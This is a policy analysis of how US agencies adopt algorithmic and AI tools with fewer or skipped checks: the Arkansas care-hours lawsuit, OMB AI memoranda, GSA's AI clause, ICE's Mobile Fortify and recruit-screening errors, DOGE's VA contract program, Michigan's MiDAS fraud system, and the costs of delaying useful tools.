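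The department had published a notice in late 2015 about renewing and combining its home-care programmes. According to a case digest by midpage, the plaintiffs said the notice did not mention the new method. The seven plaintiffs had profound disabilities and reported an average cut of 43 per cent. They described going without food, sitting in soiled clothing and missing treatments.

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state's Department of Human Services from cutting the plaintiffs' hours. The court found that money could not repair the harm and that the plaintiffs were likely to win (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*). The department argued that it had substantially complied with the notice requirement and that the beneficiaries knew about the change anyway, but the court found it likely that the department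 had not complied.

This ruling concerned notice under state law and did not decide whether the algorithm was accurate or fair. It was also provisional, and the court never made a final decision on the 2015 notice. The department had adopted a new rule by the time the later appeal came up, so the court dismissed that appeal as moot (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019).

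The months in between show that an agency can satisfy a procedural ruling while little changes for the people affected. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule. The department got an emergency rule approved the same week. State law allows such rules without public notice if there is "an imminent peril" to health, safety or welfare, or if federal law requires them. Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

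The department said the ban left it unable to enrol anyone new or to reassess the 8,800 people already in the programme. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs, replied that nurses could go back to making the decisions. But the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the federal Medicaid agency had told the state it would not approve a method based on professional discretion. The department was partly right that it had no lawful alternative, although it was in that position because of its own notice.

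The department then followed the ordinary procedure, taking public comments and holding five hearings around the state. Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018. By then, almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for a yearly assessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In April 2019 the state's high court overturned the contempt finding, five to two. The dissenters wrote that the department had offered no evidence of an emergency and appeared to have circumvented the judge's order.

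The required procedure did not remove the algorithm, because the new rule allowed the department to keep using it. The department switched to a different method in January 2019, apparently under a separate set of rules. Legal Aid soon heard from about 30 people who had lost their place in the programme under that method. The plaintiffs got most of their protection from the temporary order.

The lawsuit did expose faults that a comment period might have missed, because finding them required examining the calculations. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people. But people with cerebral palsy could have told the department in 2015 that the proposed hours were too few to keep them fed and clean, and a proper notice would have taken far less time than three years of litigation.

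### AI policies with and without comment

Agencies sometimes ask for comments when the Act doesn't require it. OMB published a draft of M-24-10 in November 2023, announced it in *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), and received 208 submissions in about five weeks. It then published a written response, as it would for a binding rule.

OMB made some substantive changes in response to comments. Several commenters worried that Chief AI Officers could waive safeguards too freely, so OMB added a yearly recertification and a public summary of each waiver. It expanded the list of presumed rights-impacting uses to include identifying suspects by their faces or other biometric features. It also moved the compliance deadline from August to December 2024 because many commenters considered the first date too early. OMB refused other requests, including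 a list of banned uses and a requirement that agencies seek comment on the documentation for individual AI systems. If OMB had accepted that last request, the legal aid office could have commented on the ranking tool itself.

OMB seems not to have published a draft of M-25-21. AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the memorandum as both proposed and enacted on 3 April 2025, and the White House announced it as finished policy. President Trump had given OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, which left little time for a comment period. Groups such as the ACLU wrote to OMB anyway, but without a draft they could not object to particular wording.

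OMB probably acted lawfully when it revised the memorandum without public comment. The AI in Government Act required OMB to publish a draft of its first memorandum for comment, but the Act's provision on later updates does not mention comment. Still, OMB did not have to explain why it dropped the duty to notify people of adverse decisions. The waiver conditions that OMB had added in response to comments remained in the revision and still bind agencies.

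More recently, comments changed AI policy at the General Services Administration (GSA). On 6 March 2026, GSA proposed a contract clause for companies that sell AI to the government. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA used its process for updating existing purchasing schedules instead of a formal rulemaking, and gave the public two weeks to comment. After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and postponed the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a second draft in June, with comments due by 3 August (Edwards, *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*, 2026). It also held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments over the summer.

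The clause took effect on 19 October, after substantial revision. Will (2026) describes most of the changes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), shows how broad the clause originally was.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for any AI capabilities (March) | Products with a language model that handles government data |
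| Ideology | A ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Subcontractors | Duties depended on a company's role (June) | Duties apply to companies that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixed performance problems (June) | At any time |

GSA also added a definition of protected information about how the government uses AI, which closely resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at the listening session. Tillipman said "Hallelujah" about the phrase "unbiased AI principles" nearly disappearing, according to Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*. Companies did not get everything they wanted. GSA kept the clause, which Palantir had wanted withdrawn, and broadened the government's right to suspend a model. Digital rights groups had shared the companies'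 concern about ideological tests, and some still worry that officials could use what remains to pressure vendors.

The example shows that comments can influence an agency even without a court to enforce the process. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation" from its own regulations, so a formal rulemaking with another comment period has yet to come. But GSA had a strong incentive to listen because it wants these companies to sell to the government. Benefit claimants don't have that leverage. The clause's narrower scope also probably excludes the ranking tool, unless the tool contains a language model.

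Companies want formal rules when agencies use AI to judge them. No federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids, and Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that contractors and lawyers have asked for one. A losing bidder is in much the same position as a claimant the ranking tool has flagged.

### Rules that AI drafts, and the good-cause exception

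Agencies have also begun to use AI to draft rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Staff heard in a presentation that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing, and the department hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a rule did not have to be perfect or even very good, and said, "We want good enough." The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

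At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the cost-cutting team DOGE used AI to find rules to repeal. Wired reported in April 2025 that the software had produced a spreadsheet of about 1,000 passages flagged as going further than the law allowed, with suggested replacements. Staff who disagreed had to justify their objections. In July, the Washington Post reported that a DOGE tool had reviewed 1,083 sections of the department's regulations in under two weeks. An employee told the paper that the tool had made several errors, misreading rules that did follow the statute.

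The models have improved a great deal since then and would probably make fewer such mistakes. AI drafting could also help the public if an agency used the time it saved to study objections. But even an excellent draft can't include facts that nobody has given the agency, such as how a braking rule would work on an old freight line. Railway workers and companies can supply those facts during the comment period. An agency can therefore draft faster without losing this check, as long as it still takes comments.

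Skipping comment as well poses a greater risk. The Act lets an agency do so for "good cause", when notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A bridge inspector who finds that a common type of bolt is failing shouldn't have to wait two months for a safety rule. In April 2025, however, President Trump told agencies to use the exception, where it applied, to repeal regulations that were unlawful on their face. Thompson Grants' *OMB Memo Provides Agency Guidance on Deregulation* quotes the reasoning that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest.

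That argument works if everyone agrees that the regulation is unlawful. When they disagree, as they often do, commenters could show that the agency has misread the statute. The Housing Department employee's complaint shows how the two problems might combine. If AI wrongly marks a regulation as unlawful and a busy official accepts the answer, the agency could cite that conclusion as its reason for skipping public comment. There seems to be no public record of an agency doing all of this for a single rule. Opponents could sue afterwards, and courts usually read the exception narrowly, but people would lose the regulation's protection in the meantime.

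Agencies were skipping public comment long before AI. GAO found in 2012 that they had published about 35 per cent of major rules from 2003 through 2010 without first proposing them, most often by citing good cause. In GAO's sample of 123 such major rules, agencies invited comments afterwards on 77, but never followed up on 26 of those. Late comments are better than none, but an agency has less reason to reconsider a rule that people are already obeying.

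### Whether comments improve rules

GAO also found that when agencies did respond to late comments, they often changed the rule. That is encouraging, though the changes may not all have been improvements. Yackee and Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Businesses may have sent more useful information, since they know what a rule will cost them. But an agency that hears mostly from businesses will learn less about how a rule affects other people. For the ranking tool, the vendor would certainly comment, while the pensioners would depend on a legal aid office having time to comment for them.

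Large numbers of comments don't seem to make up for this. Balla and colleagues (2020) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns at the Environmental Protection Agency and found that the final rules generally did not make the changes the campaigns requested. This is less undemocratic than it sounds, because a comment period is not a vote. The legal aid office's one letter about small pensions should count for more than 10,000 identical emails, since it contains a fact the agency can check.

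Large numbers of comments still take agencies time and work to process. Caputo cites a revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles, in which the government took three years to change one number and had to process 700,000 comments. Many comments may also be fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that some 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted millions of them in the names of real people, and one college student had generated more than seven million.

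Those fakes were fairly crude. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. Weiss told officials, who removed them. Today's models write far better, and anyone can use them cheaply.

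But some machine-written comments can be useful. A claimant who struggles with English could use a chatbot to describe a real problem clearly, and the agency should want to read that. The danger is that chatbots can also invent experiences. If 500 comments describe pensioners whose payments stopped, and a chatbot made up 480 of them, the agency could waste months on the false ones or dismiss the 20 real ones. Checking who sent each comment would help prevent impersonation, but it might deter people who fear the agency.

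Agencies will probably need AI to sort this many comments, and Caputo argues that courts and the public could use the same tools to examine how an agency reached its decision. Sorting works well for common complaints, but the most valuable comment may be one that nobody else made. A summary of the 40 largest themes in the ranking-tool docket could leave out the letter about small pensions, which the agency would still have a legal duty to answer.

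## Cases in which checks were skipped, delayed or reduced

The public usually learns about a skipped check after something goes wrong, an employee talks to a reporter or somebody sues. Such cases can show how a failure happened, but not how often failures happen. If ten agencies launched untested tools and one tool failed, only that one would make the news. These cases also don't prove that the skipped check would have helped. It would have helped only if reviewers had looked in the right place and someone had acted on what they found.

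### Mobile Fortify

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs of their faces or fingerprints. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the systems that return possible matches. In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE lists faster identification as the main benefit. Speed could also help the person stopped, since a correct match to a citizen's record might end the stop within a minute.

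Officers had the facial recognition app well before ICE finished most of the checks on it. The early dates below come from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) and Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Officials complete a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that helps them decide whether the app needs a full PIA |
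| 3 April 2025 | OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21 |
| Early May 2025 | CBP starts using the app |
| 20 May 2025 | ICE starts using it |
| 26 June 2025 | The news site 404 Media reveals that ICE has the app |
| 28 January 2026 | Homeland Security's inventory lists ICE's testing, impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeals as in progress |
| 3 April 2026 | M-25-21's deadline passes with the app in use and no updated inventory |

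According to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), the threshold analysis called for a privacy impact assessment (PIA), but ICE never did one specifically for the Mobile Fortify app. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that department policy expects a full PIA for apps that collect biometric and location data, but officials treated the short form as enough.

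Agencies often rely on an older privacy impact assessment (PIA) for a related system, and the D.C. Circuit let the Transportation Security Administration do so in the airport scanner case. But CBP had mainly used this kind of technology at ports of entry, where travellers expect an identity check. A PIA written for airports would probably barely address an officer's ability to photograph anyone on the street with a phone, without notice or consent.

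The AI checks are a harder case because OMB changed the rules 47 days before ICE launched the app. Under M-24-10, ICE would have had to finish its tests and impact assessment before using the app, unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. The replacement, M-25-21, gave agencies a year to document their safeguards, so ICE could argue that it was only using the time OMB had allowed. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says* points out that M-25-21 already existed when the app went live, and the memo calls for an assessment before deployment. Both readings have some support in the text, though a grace period makes more sense for tools already in use than for new ones.

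Whichever reading is right, eight months after Mobile Fortify's launch ICE still wrote that it would identify the app's potential impacts during its assessment. In January it was also still developing its monitoring protocols, while CBP called its own protocols for the same app sufficient. ICE reported only the security authorisation as complete. ICE's answer names two systems, neither called Mobile Fortify, so it may describe the platforms behind the app.

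Few misidentifications are publicly known. In January 2026, 404 Media reported on testimony in an Oregon court case about a woman whom agents had scanned twice with the app, which returned two different names, both wrong. She was already in custody, so the errors did not cause her arrest. In a lawsuit the same month, Illinois and Chicago claimed that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate from one known case and a count of scans, because most wrong matches would never reach a courtroom.

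The larger the database, the more false matches a search is likely to produce. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. If a system wrongly matched two different people once in every 100 million comparisons, a search through 1.2 billion images would produce 12 false matches on average, while a search through 10 million would produce an average of one false match in every ten searches. An agency can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but the system will then miss more true ones.

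Homeland Security has defended the app as a lawful tool that uses a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited CBP immigration data. Those are the right precautions, but the department does not seem to have published the threshold or the resulting error rate. The app returned two wrong names for one woman, which suggests that the threshold was too low for photographs taken in the field, or that the app also displays weak matches.

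How officers use a match probably matters more than the exact error rate. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, which an officer could trust over a birth certificate. If officers work this way, a rare error could put a citizen in detention, and an appeal process would be most valuable on the day of the arrest.

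Testing the app on hurried photographs of people looking away would probably have exposed the kind of error that occurred in Oregon. The result would have been much less likely to stop the launch, because OMB sets no maximum error rate and the agencies badly wanted the app. Techdirt argues that the agencies already knew the app could not do what the department claimed, in which case they did not lack information. A finished impact assessment might still have led to a rule about birth certificates, because someone would have had to write down what happens to a person the app misidentifies.

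The app can also affect a growing number of people. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported on a Homeland Security document that describes plans to give the technology to local police. A check that ICE postponed in 2025 would now have to cover officers who don't work for the federal government. If the check found a conflict with one of the department's own prohibitions, the department's Chief AI Officer could now waive that prohibition.

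### Recruits in the wrong training course

In autumn 2025 ICE was trying to hire thousands of officers quickly. Recruits with law enforcement experience took a four-week online course, while the others had to attend an eight-week course at a federal academy in Georgia. Two officials told NBC News that an AI tool had put many recruits without that experience in the online course. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* explains that the tool treated the word "officer" in a résumé as evidence of a law enforcement career, so it selected people who had been another kind of officer or had only written that they hoped to become an ICE officer.

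ICE found the mistake after a few weeks, began reading new hires' résumés by hand, and started calling recruits back for the full course. The officials didn't know how many recruits had missed training or whether any of them had begun making arrests. They said field offices give officers further training before they go out, and that the affected recruits had probably received it. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie's Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error* reports that the department called the error a snag affecting about 200 of 12,000 hires, and said it had sent them for full training.

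That is under 2 per cent of the hires, but the officials told NBC that the tool had marked most new applicants as former law enforcement officers. Both could be true if staff corrected many of the errors before anyone started a course, or if the tool sorted only some of the applicants. No arrest or injury has been publicly linked to one of these recruits.

The tool that made this error was probably not the résumé tool in Homeland Security's inventory, for which ICE wrote that it would identify potential impacts during a later assessment. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) could not establish whether they were the same, but ICE reported that the inventory tool came into use in January 2026, months after the error. The inventory tool also uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates, and a language model would be less likely than a simple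 keyword filter to mistake a loan officer for a police officer.

But ICE was already using AI on résumés before January. In November 2025 its acting chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said his office had received about 60,000 applications and used AI to go through "a huge amount of resumes" in three or four days. Nextgov's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025) reports that Goetz estimated that this saved at least two years of work and said that people validated the AI's results. MeriTalk describes a "strike team" that standardised the applicants' data so that AI could read them. These were applications to the technology office, so this may have been yet another tool.

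ICE could also have entered the wrong start date, since it left out the date for its translation tool. But if the January date is right, a different tool from the one in that entry misplaced the recruits. That tool's impact assessment may have been late or missing, or ICE may never have considered whether it needed one. The unfinished assessment in the inventory is therefore not evidence about what caused the error.

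A simple test would probably have caught the error. If, for example, half of the people the tool put in the online course did not belong there, someone who read ten of their résumés at random would have had about a one-in-1,000 chance of seeing no mistake. The check would have taken less than an hour, and any recruiter could have done it.

A broader review might have missed the error at ICE, because it seemed to benefit the applicants. In the 2026 hiring memo, Kupor tells agencies to check the accuracy of résumé screening by sampling, with particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant. That protects applicants from unfair rejection, but the ICE error put at risk people who might meet an officer with half the training. A reviewer who sampled only rejected applications would not have found it.

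The AI error was one of several problems with the hiring drive. In December 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the department had moved too quickly to hire and train deportation officers, according to Scripps News' *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* (2026). *ICE recruit retook test 32 times before passing under loosened training rules* (Newhouse, 2026) describes one result. A supervisor of background checks had warned in 2025 that ICE was hiring scores of officers without basic vetting, according to ABC News' *ICE whistleblower warned of 'unprecedented lowering of standards' during hiring spree* (2026). An agency in this much of a hurry could have put recruits in the wrong course without AI, but the software let it repeat the mistake many times before anyone noticed.

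### The list of contracts to cancel

In early 2025 DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, wanted to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the team with no background in health care or government, wrote a program that used a general-purpose language model to judge them. ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis in June 2025.

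The program gave the model roughly the first 10,000 characters of a contract, only a few pages. A contract's opening pages often consist of standard legal terms, with the work described later. The model had to judge whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. Lavingia instructed it to spare work that directly supported patient care and to mark as munchable work that the department's own staff could do. But the model had no information about what those staff could do or how busy they were.

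The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, though some were worth only around $35,000. Anyone who compared a few of the values with the department's purchasing records would have seen that something was wrong.

The program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable." ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. The software may not have caused these cancellations, since officials were already looking for savings and could have chosen some of the same contracts without it. ProPublica did not show that any patient was harmed.

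The department said that its own employees, including the staff responsible for the contracts, examined them before it cancelled any. Lavingia also told ProPublica that the code had made mistakes and that nobody should simply follow its output. This arrangement was reasonable if the reviewers knew the contracts well. An employee who runs the laboratory would know that the sequencer needs maintenance, but an official who saw only a list of contracts, each with a false value of $34 million and a recommendation to cancel, would have had little reason to save any of them. The department hasn't published a record of what the reviewers saw or how often they rejected the software's recommendations.

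It isn't clear that anyone skipped an AI check that applied. M-24-10 was still in force when Lavingia wrote the program, but OMB's lists of consequential uses focused mostly on decisions about individuals and on physical safety. Cancelling a hospital's contract can affect patients without being a decision about any one of them, so the department might have concluded in good faith that the tool needed no impact assessment. It could still have tested the tool without an order from OMB, and a test would have exposed the false values.

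### What GAO could not learn about DOGE

DOGE also raised the more basic question of who could get into agencies' systems, which GAO examined in an audit that ran from March 2025 to September 2026. The audit concerned access to data more than AI, and it is not evidence that an AI tool harmed anyone. It is relevant because AI tools need data, and security and privacy checks are supposed to leave a record of who could see or change that data.

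GAO asked six agencies which systems their DOGE teams could use and how the agencies had protected those systems. Bracken (2026) describes the responses in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*.

| Agency | What it told GAO | What GAO could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Team members had various levels of access to eight systems; six had a privacy briefing and four finished security training | Whether the protections were adequate, because the bureau gave limited documentation |
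| Education | Two of six team members had access to its systems and network | How much access they had, and whether they could alter or delete web content |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Two team members took privacy and security training | Whether they needed further training to use a contracts system |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Some information about access to systems | Whether the team followed security rules |
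| Small Business Administration, Veterans Affairs | Nothing | Everything GAO had asked about |

Across the first four agencies, DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, including ones for personnel, finance and grants. GAO could not determine the extent of that access. An official who approves access should know whether it lets a person change a contract file or only read it.

The agencies gave several reasons for withholding information. Three cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau complained that the requests placed "an undue burden on its operations". A lawyer for the oceanic agency argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. Democrats had requested the audit, so an agency might well have seen it as partisan. GAO replied that the law entitled it to the information and that these same agencies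 had routinely provided such material for earlier cybersecurity audits, which makes their objections hard to believe.

None of this shows that a DOGE employee misused anyone's data, and the training records suggest that parts of the ordinary process worked at two of the agencies. But GAO concluded that Congress and the public lack assurance that the six agencies had the necessary controls. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose DOGE team had built the contract program, did not answer GAO's questions about what else the team could access.

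Without the records, an auditor can't tell whether agencies skipped access checks or completed them and refused to show the paperwork. Faster approval wouldn't explain the refusals, because even an agency that approved access in a day would have a form to hand over.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Almost none of the federal cases comes with an error rate, so it helps to look at an older state system. From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS did much the same job as the fraud-ranking tool, but until 2015 it could also find a person guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. It relied largely on fixed rules, and OMB's memoranda, which didn't exist yet, would not have applied to a state agency.

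One of the rules led the software to treat truthful reports as fraud. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the software sometimes spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. The software would assign her $400 for every week, including the nine in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing, and treat those reports as false.

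MiDAS sent these people a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking once they found work. If they didn't answer in time, the software could find that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

In 2017 the agency reported the results of a review of these findings.

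| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| Software with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 fraud findings were wrong. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake, but the penalty was for fraud.

The difference between the two rows suggests that human involvement reduced errors, although staff may also have received different kinds of cases. Even at the lower error rate, an agency would have been wrong about more than two in five people. That should concern any federal official who drops other safeguards because a person reviews the output.

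A trial on a few hundred old claims, with an experienced investigator checking each result, would almost certainly have exposed an error rate of 85 per cent. People had a right to appeal, but many missed the deadline because they didn't know they had been accused. The federal government has since made a similar problem more likely by dropping M-24-10's duty to notify people of adverse decisions, though other laws still require notice of many such decisions.

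Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, after nearly two years, and later refunded about $21 million. Some of the people affected sued, and the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle their case, by which time some had waited almost nine years. The software may well have saved staff time in 2013, but a fair account of the savings would include the review, the refunds and the settlement.

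### A translation tool with no reported harm

ICE began using its translation tool in June 2025, a year before the public inventory showed it in use. The tool, developed with Microsoft's Azure cloud service, translates conversations in real time. FedScoop reported no harm from it.

A good argument for deploying such a tool quickly is that an officer who can't find an interpreter may otherwise rely on gestures or a relative's English, or keep the person waiting in custody for a long time. If the tool correctly translates "I need my heart medicine," it helps someone who would not have had that translation if review had taken another six months. ICE may also have completed its safeguards before June 2025 and only neglected to update the inventory.

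But the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the tool works well. If it translates "I left because they threatened my brother" as "I left with my brother", the officer gets a clear English sentence and the speaker may never find out. The mistake could affect the case months later, when a lawyer notices that two statements don't agree and an official concludes that the person lied. ICE could measure the problem by having interpreters check the tool's translations of 200 recorded interviews. It does not seem to have published such a test.

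The Transportation Security Administration's AskTSA assistant, in use since December 2024, sorted travellers' questions and summarised them for human agents. Its mistakes were easier to see. If it filed a question about baby formula under lost luggage, the agent could read the original message and correct the error. FedScoop reported no harm from AskTSA either, which is more reassuring in this case because an ordinary employee could notice a mistake and easily fix it. The department deleted the tool's inventory entry in 2026 without giving a reason.

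### Which failures a check would have prevented

The cases divide according to how likely it is that a completed check would have prevented the harm.

| Would a completed check have prevented it? | Case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | Recruits in the wrong course | Reading a few résumés would have exposed the error |
| Probably | Michigan's false fraud findings | A trial on old claims would have shown that most findings were wrong |
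| Probably | False values for Veterans Affairs contracts | The department already had the correct figures |
| Probably not | The launch of Mobile Fortify | The agencies wanted the app, and no rule set a maximum error rate |
| Cannot be judged | Cancelled Veterans Affairs contracts | Nobody has published what the human reviewers saw |
| Cannot be judged | DOGE's access to data | Agencies withheld the records |
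| Cannot be judged | The translation tool | No test results are public, and errors are hard to notice |

Where a check would probably have prevented the failure, the agency could have found the fault easily, and nobody would have defended it. ICE did not want untrained recruits in the field, and DOGE had no use for a list with the wrong prices. A short, competent check would have been enough. The same is probably true of the Arkansas care-hours algorithm, where the missing check was proper notice.

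Mobile Fortify is closer to the case of Microsoft's government cloud, where reviewers completed their work and reported serious doubts, but FedRAMP approved the product anyway. More testing can't settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Either someone outside the programme needs the power to reject the tool, or the agency needs a limit that it set before committing to the tool.

Agencies could settle some of the uncertain cases fairly easily. Veterans Affairs could publish how often its reviewers rejected the software's advice, and ICE could have interpreters check a sample of translations. The six agencies could give GAO the access logs and training records that it spent 18 months trying to get.

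## What the checks cost and the case for fewer of them

Delaying a useful tool can do as much harm as deploying a faulty one, but the harm from delay is seldom reported. A reporter can interview a claimant whom software wrongly accused of fraud, but would struggle to find a patient whose cancer a tool would have caught if the agency hadn't still been reviewing it. Supporters of streamlining can fairly say that a list of AI failures is lopsided because it leaves out the harm from delay.

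Advocates of fewer checks also argue that paperwork takes up time that staff could spend testing, and that overlapping rules lead cautious officials to refuse safe uses. Employees who can't get an approved tool may then turn to an unapproved one. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

### What agencies say holds them back

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management* (July 2025) is the fullest official account of what makes it hard for agencies to use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. GAO asked 12 agencies about the obstacles they faced. It did not ask whether fewer checks would help, but the obstacles they reported suggest an answer.

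| Obstacle | Agencies reporting it, out of 12 | Would fewer checks help? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing federal policy, including on security, privacy and purchasing | 10 | Probably |
| Too little computing power or other technical resources | 8 | No |
| Too little money | 7 | No |
| Trouble hiring and training experts | 6 | Only by reducing their work |
| Trouble keeping staff rules on AI up to date | 6 | Not much |
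| Biased or false outputs | 5 | No |
| Data security rules that may prevent research | 5 | Yes, at some risk to the data |
| Delays in FedRAMP authorisation | 3 | Yes |

The most common complaint officials made to GAO was that existing policy might not account for generative AI or could present obstacles. This supports the case for streamlining, but GAO did not measure how many projects had stopped or for how long. It found that generative AI uses at 11 of the agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The obstacles didn't prevent rapid growth, although agencies were still planning, buying or building more than half of those uses.

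Some checks interfere with others. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that privacy policy can stop them from sharing information with other agencies, including information about the risks of generative AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), getting approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to collect feedback from users can take six to nine months. Suppose the benefits agency wants to ask 500 claimants flagged by its fraud-ranking tool how long they waited and whether they missed a rent payment. The survey would be one of the best ways to find out whether the tool harms people, but the agency could wait months for approval under a law Congress wrote to protect the public from the burden of answering questions.

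There is less evidence that paperwork in general takes staff away from testing. No agency seems to have published how many hours an impact assessment takes. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some required information about safeguards. Overworked staff might leave such gaps, but so might staff who had time and didn't think the form was important.

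The complaint about excessive caution has better support. Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies, and several who had successfully expanded a pilot stressed that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. The Office of Personnel Management also complained of excessive caution when it issued its hiring memo. But Brookings also suggests that staff may have become more reluctant because DOGE linked AI to job cuts, and a shorter form won't reassure someone who expects the software to replace them. Langevin reports that agencies and vendors struggle to tell at what stage of a purchase they should do a risk or impact assessment, which OMB could clarify without removing any safeguard.

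The claim about unapproved tools is plausible but hard to test. All the agencies in GAO's review that allowed generative AI restricted it in some way. The General Services Administration and Homeland Security, for example, let staff use commercial tools only with public information. A caseworker with 40 long files to read might be tempted to paste them into a chatbot on a personal phone. There seems to be no good public count of federal employees who do this, and those who do have reason to hide it. If many do, a slow approval process exposes the data it is meant to protect. An agency could learn something by comparing visits to public chatbots on its network before and after it offers an approved one.

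### What a year's delay could cost

Waiting for an ordinary office tool can use up a lot of staff time. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a State Department official's estimate that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average. At that rate, a department with 10,000 users that waited six months for a similar tool would lose 520,000 hours, or a year's work by 250 people. The official helps promote AI in the department, so the estimate may be too high, but even a quarter of that saving would justify approving such tools quickly once they pass a security review.

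Medical AI can help doctors detect disease as well as save time. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported on a trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 per cent. The AI did not cause more false alarms.

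At the Swedish rates, a screening programme whose patients have 1,000 breast cancers a year would detect 805 of them at screening with AI and 738 without. If the programme adopted AI a year late, screening would therefore miss 67 cancers that it could have caught. This assumes that the tool works as well there as it did in Sweden, that the programme's current results match those of two Swedish radiologists, and that it could have started using the tool for everyone at once. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each scan, so their gain could be different. Doctors find most missed cancers later, so the delay would not mean 67 deaths, but some of the cancers will be harder to treat by then.

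Even with these assumptions, 67 may be too high. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 12 per cent reduction in the 262 cancers that ordinary screening would miss is about 31 a year. The second estimate is lower because screening with AI found more cancers overall, probably including some that would not have caused symptoms before the next appointment.

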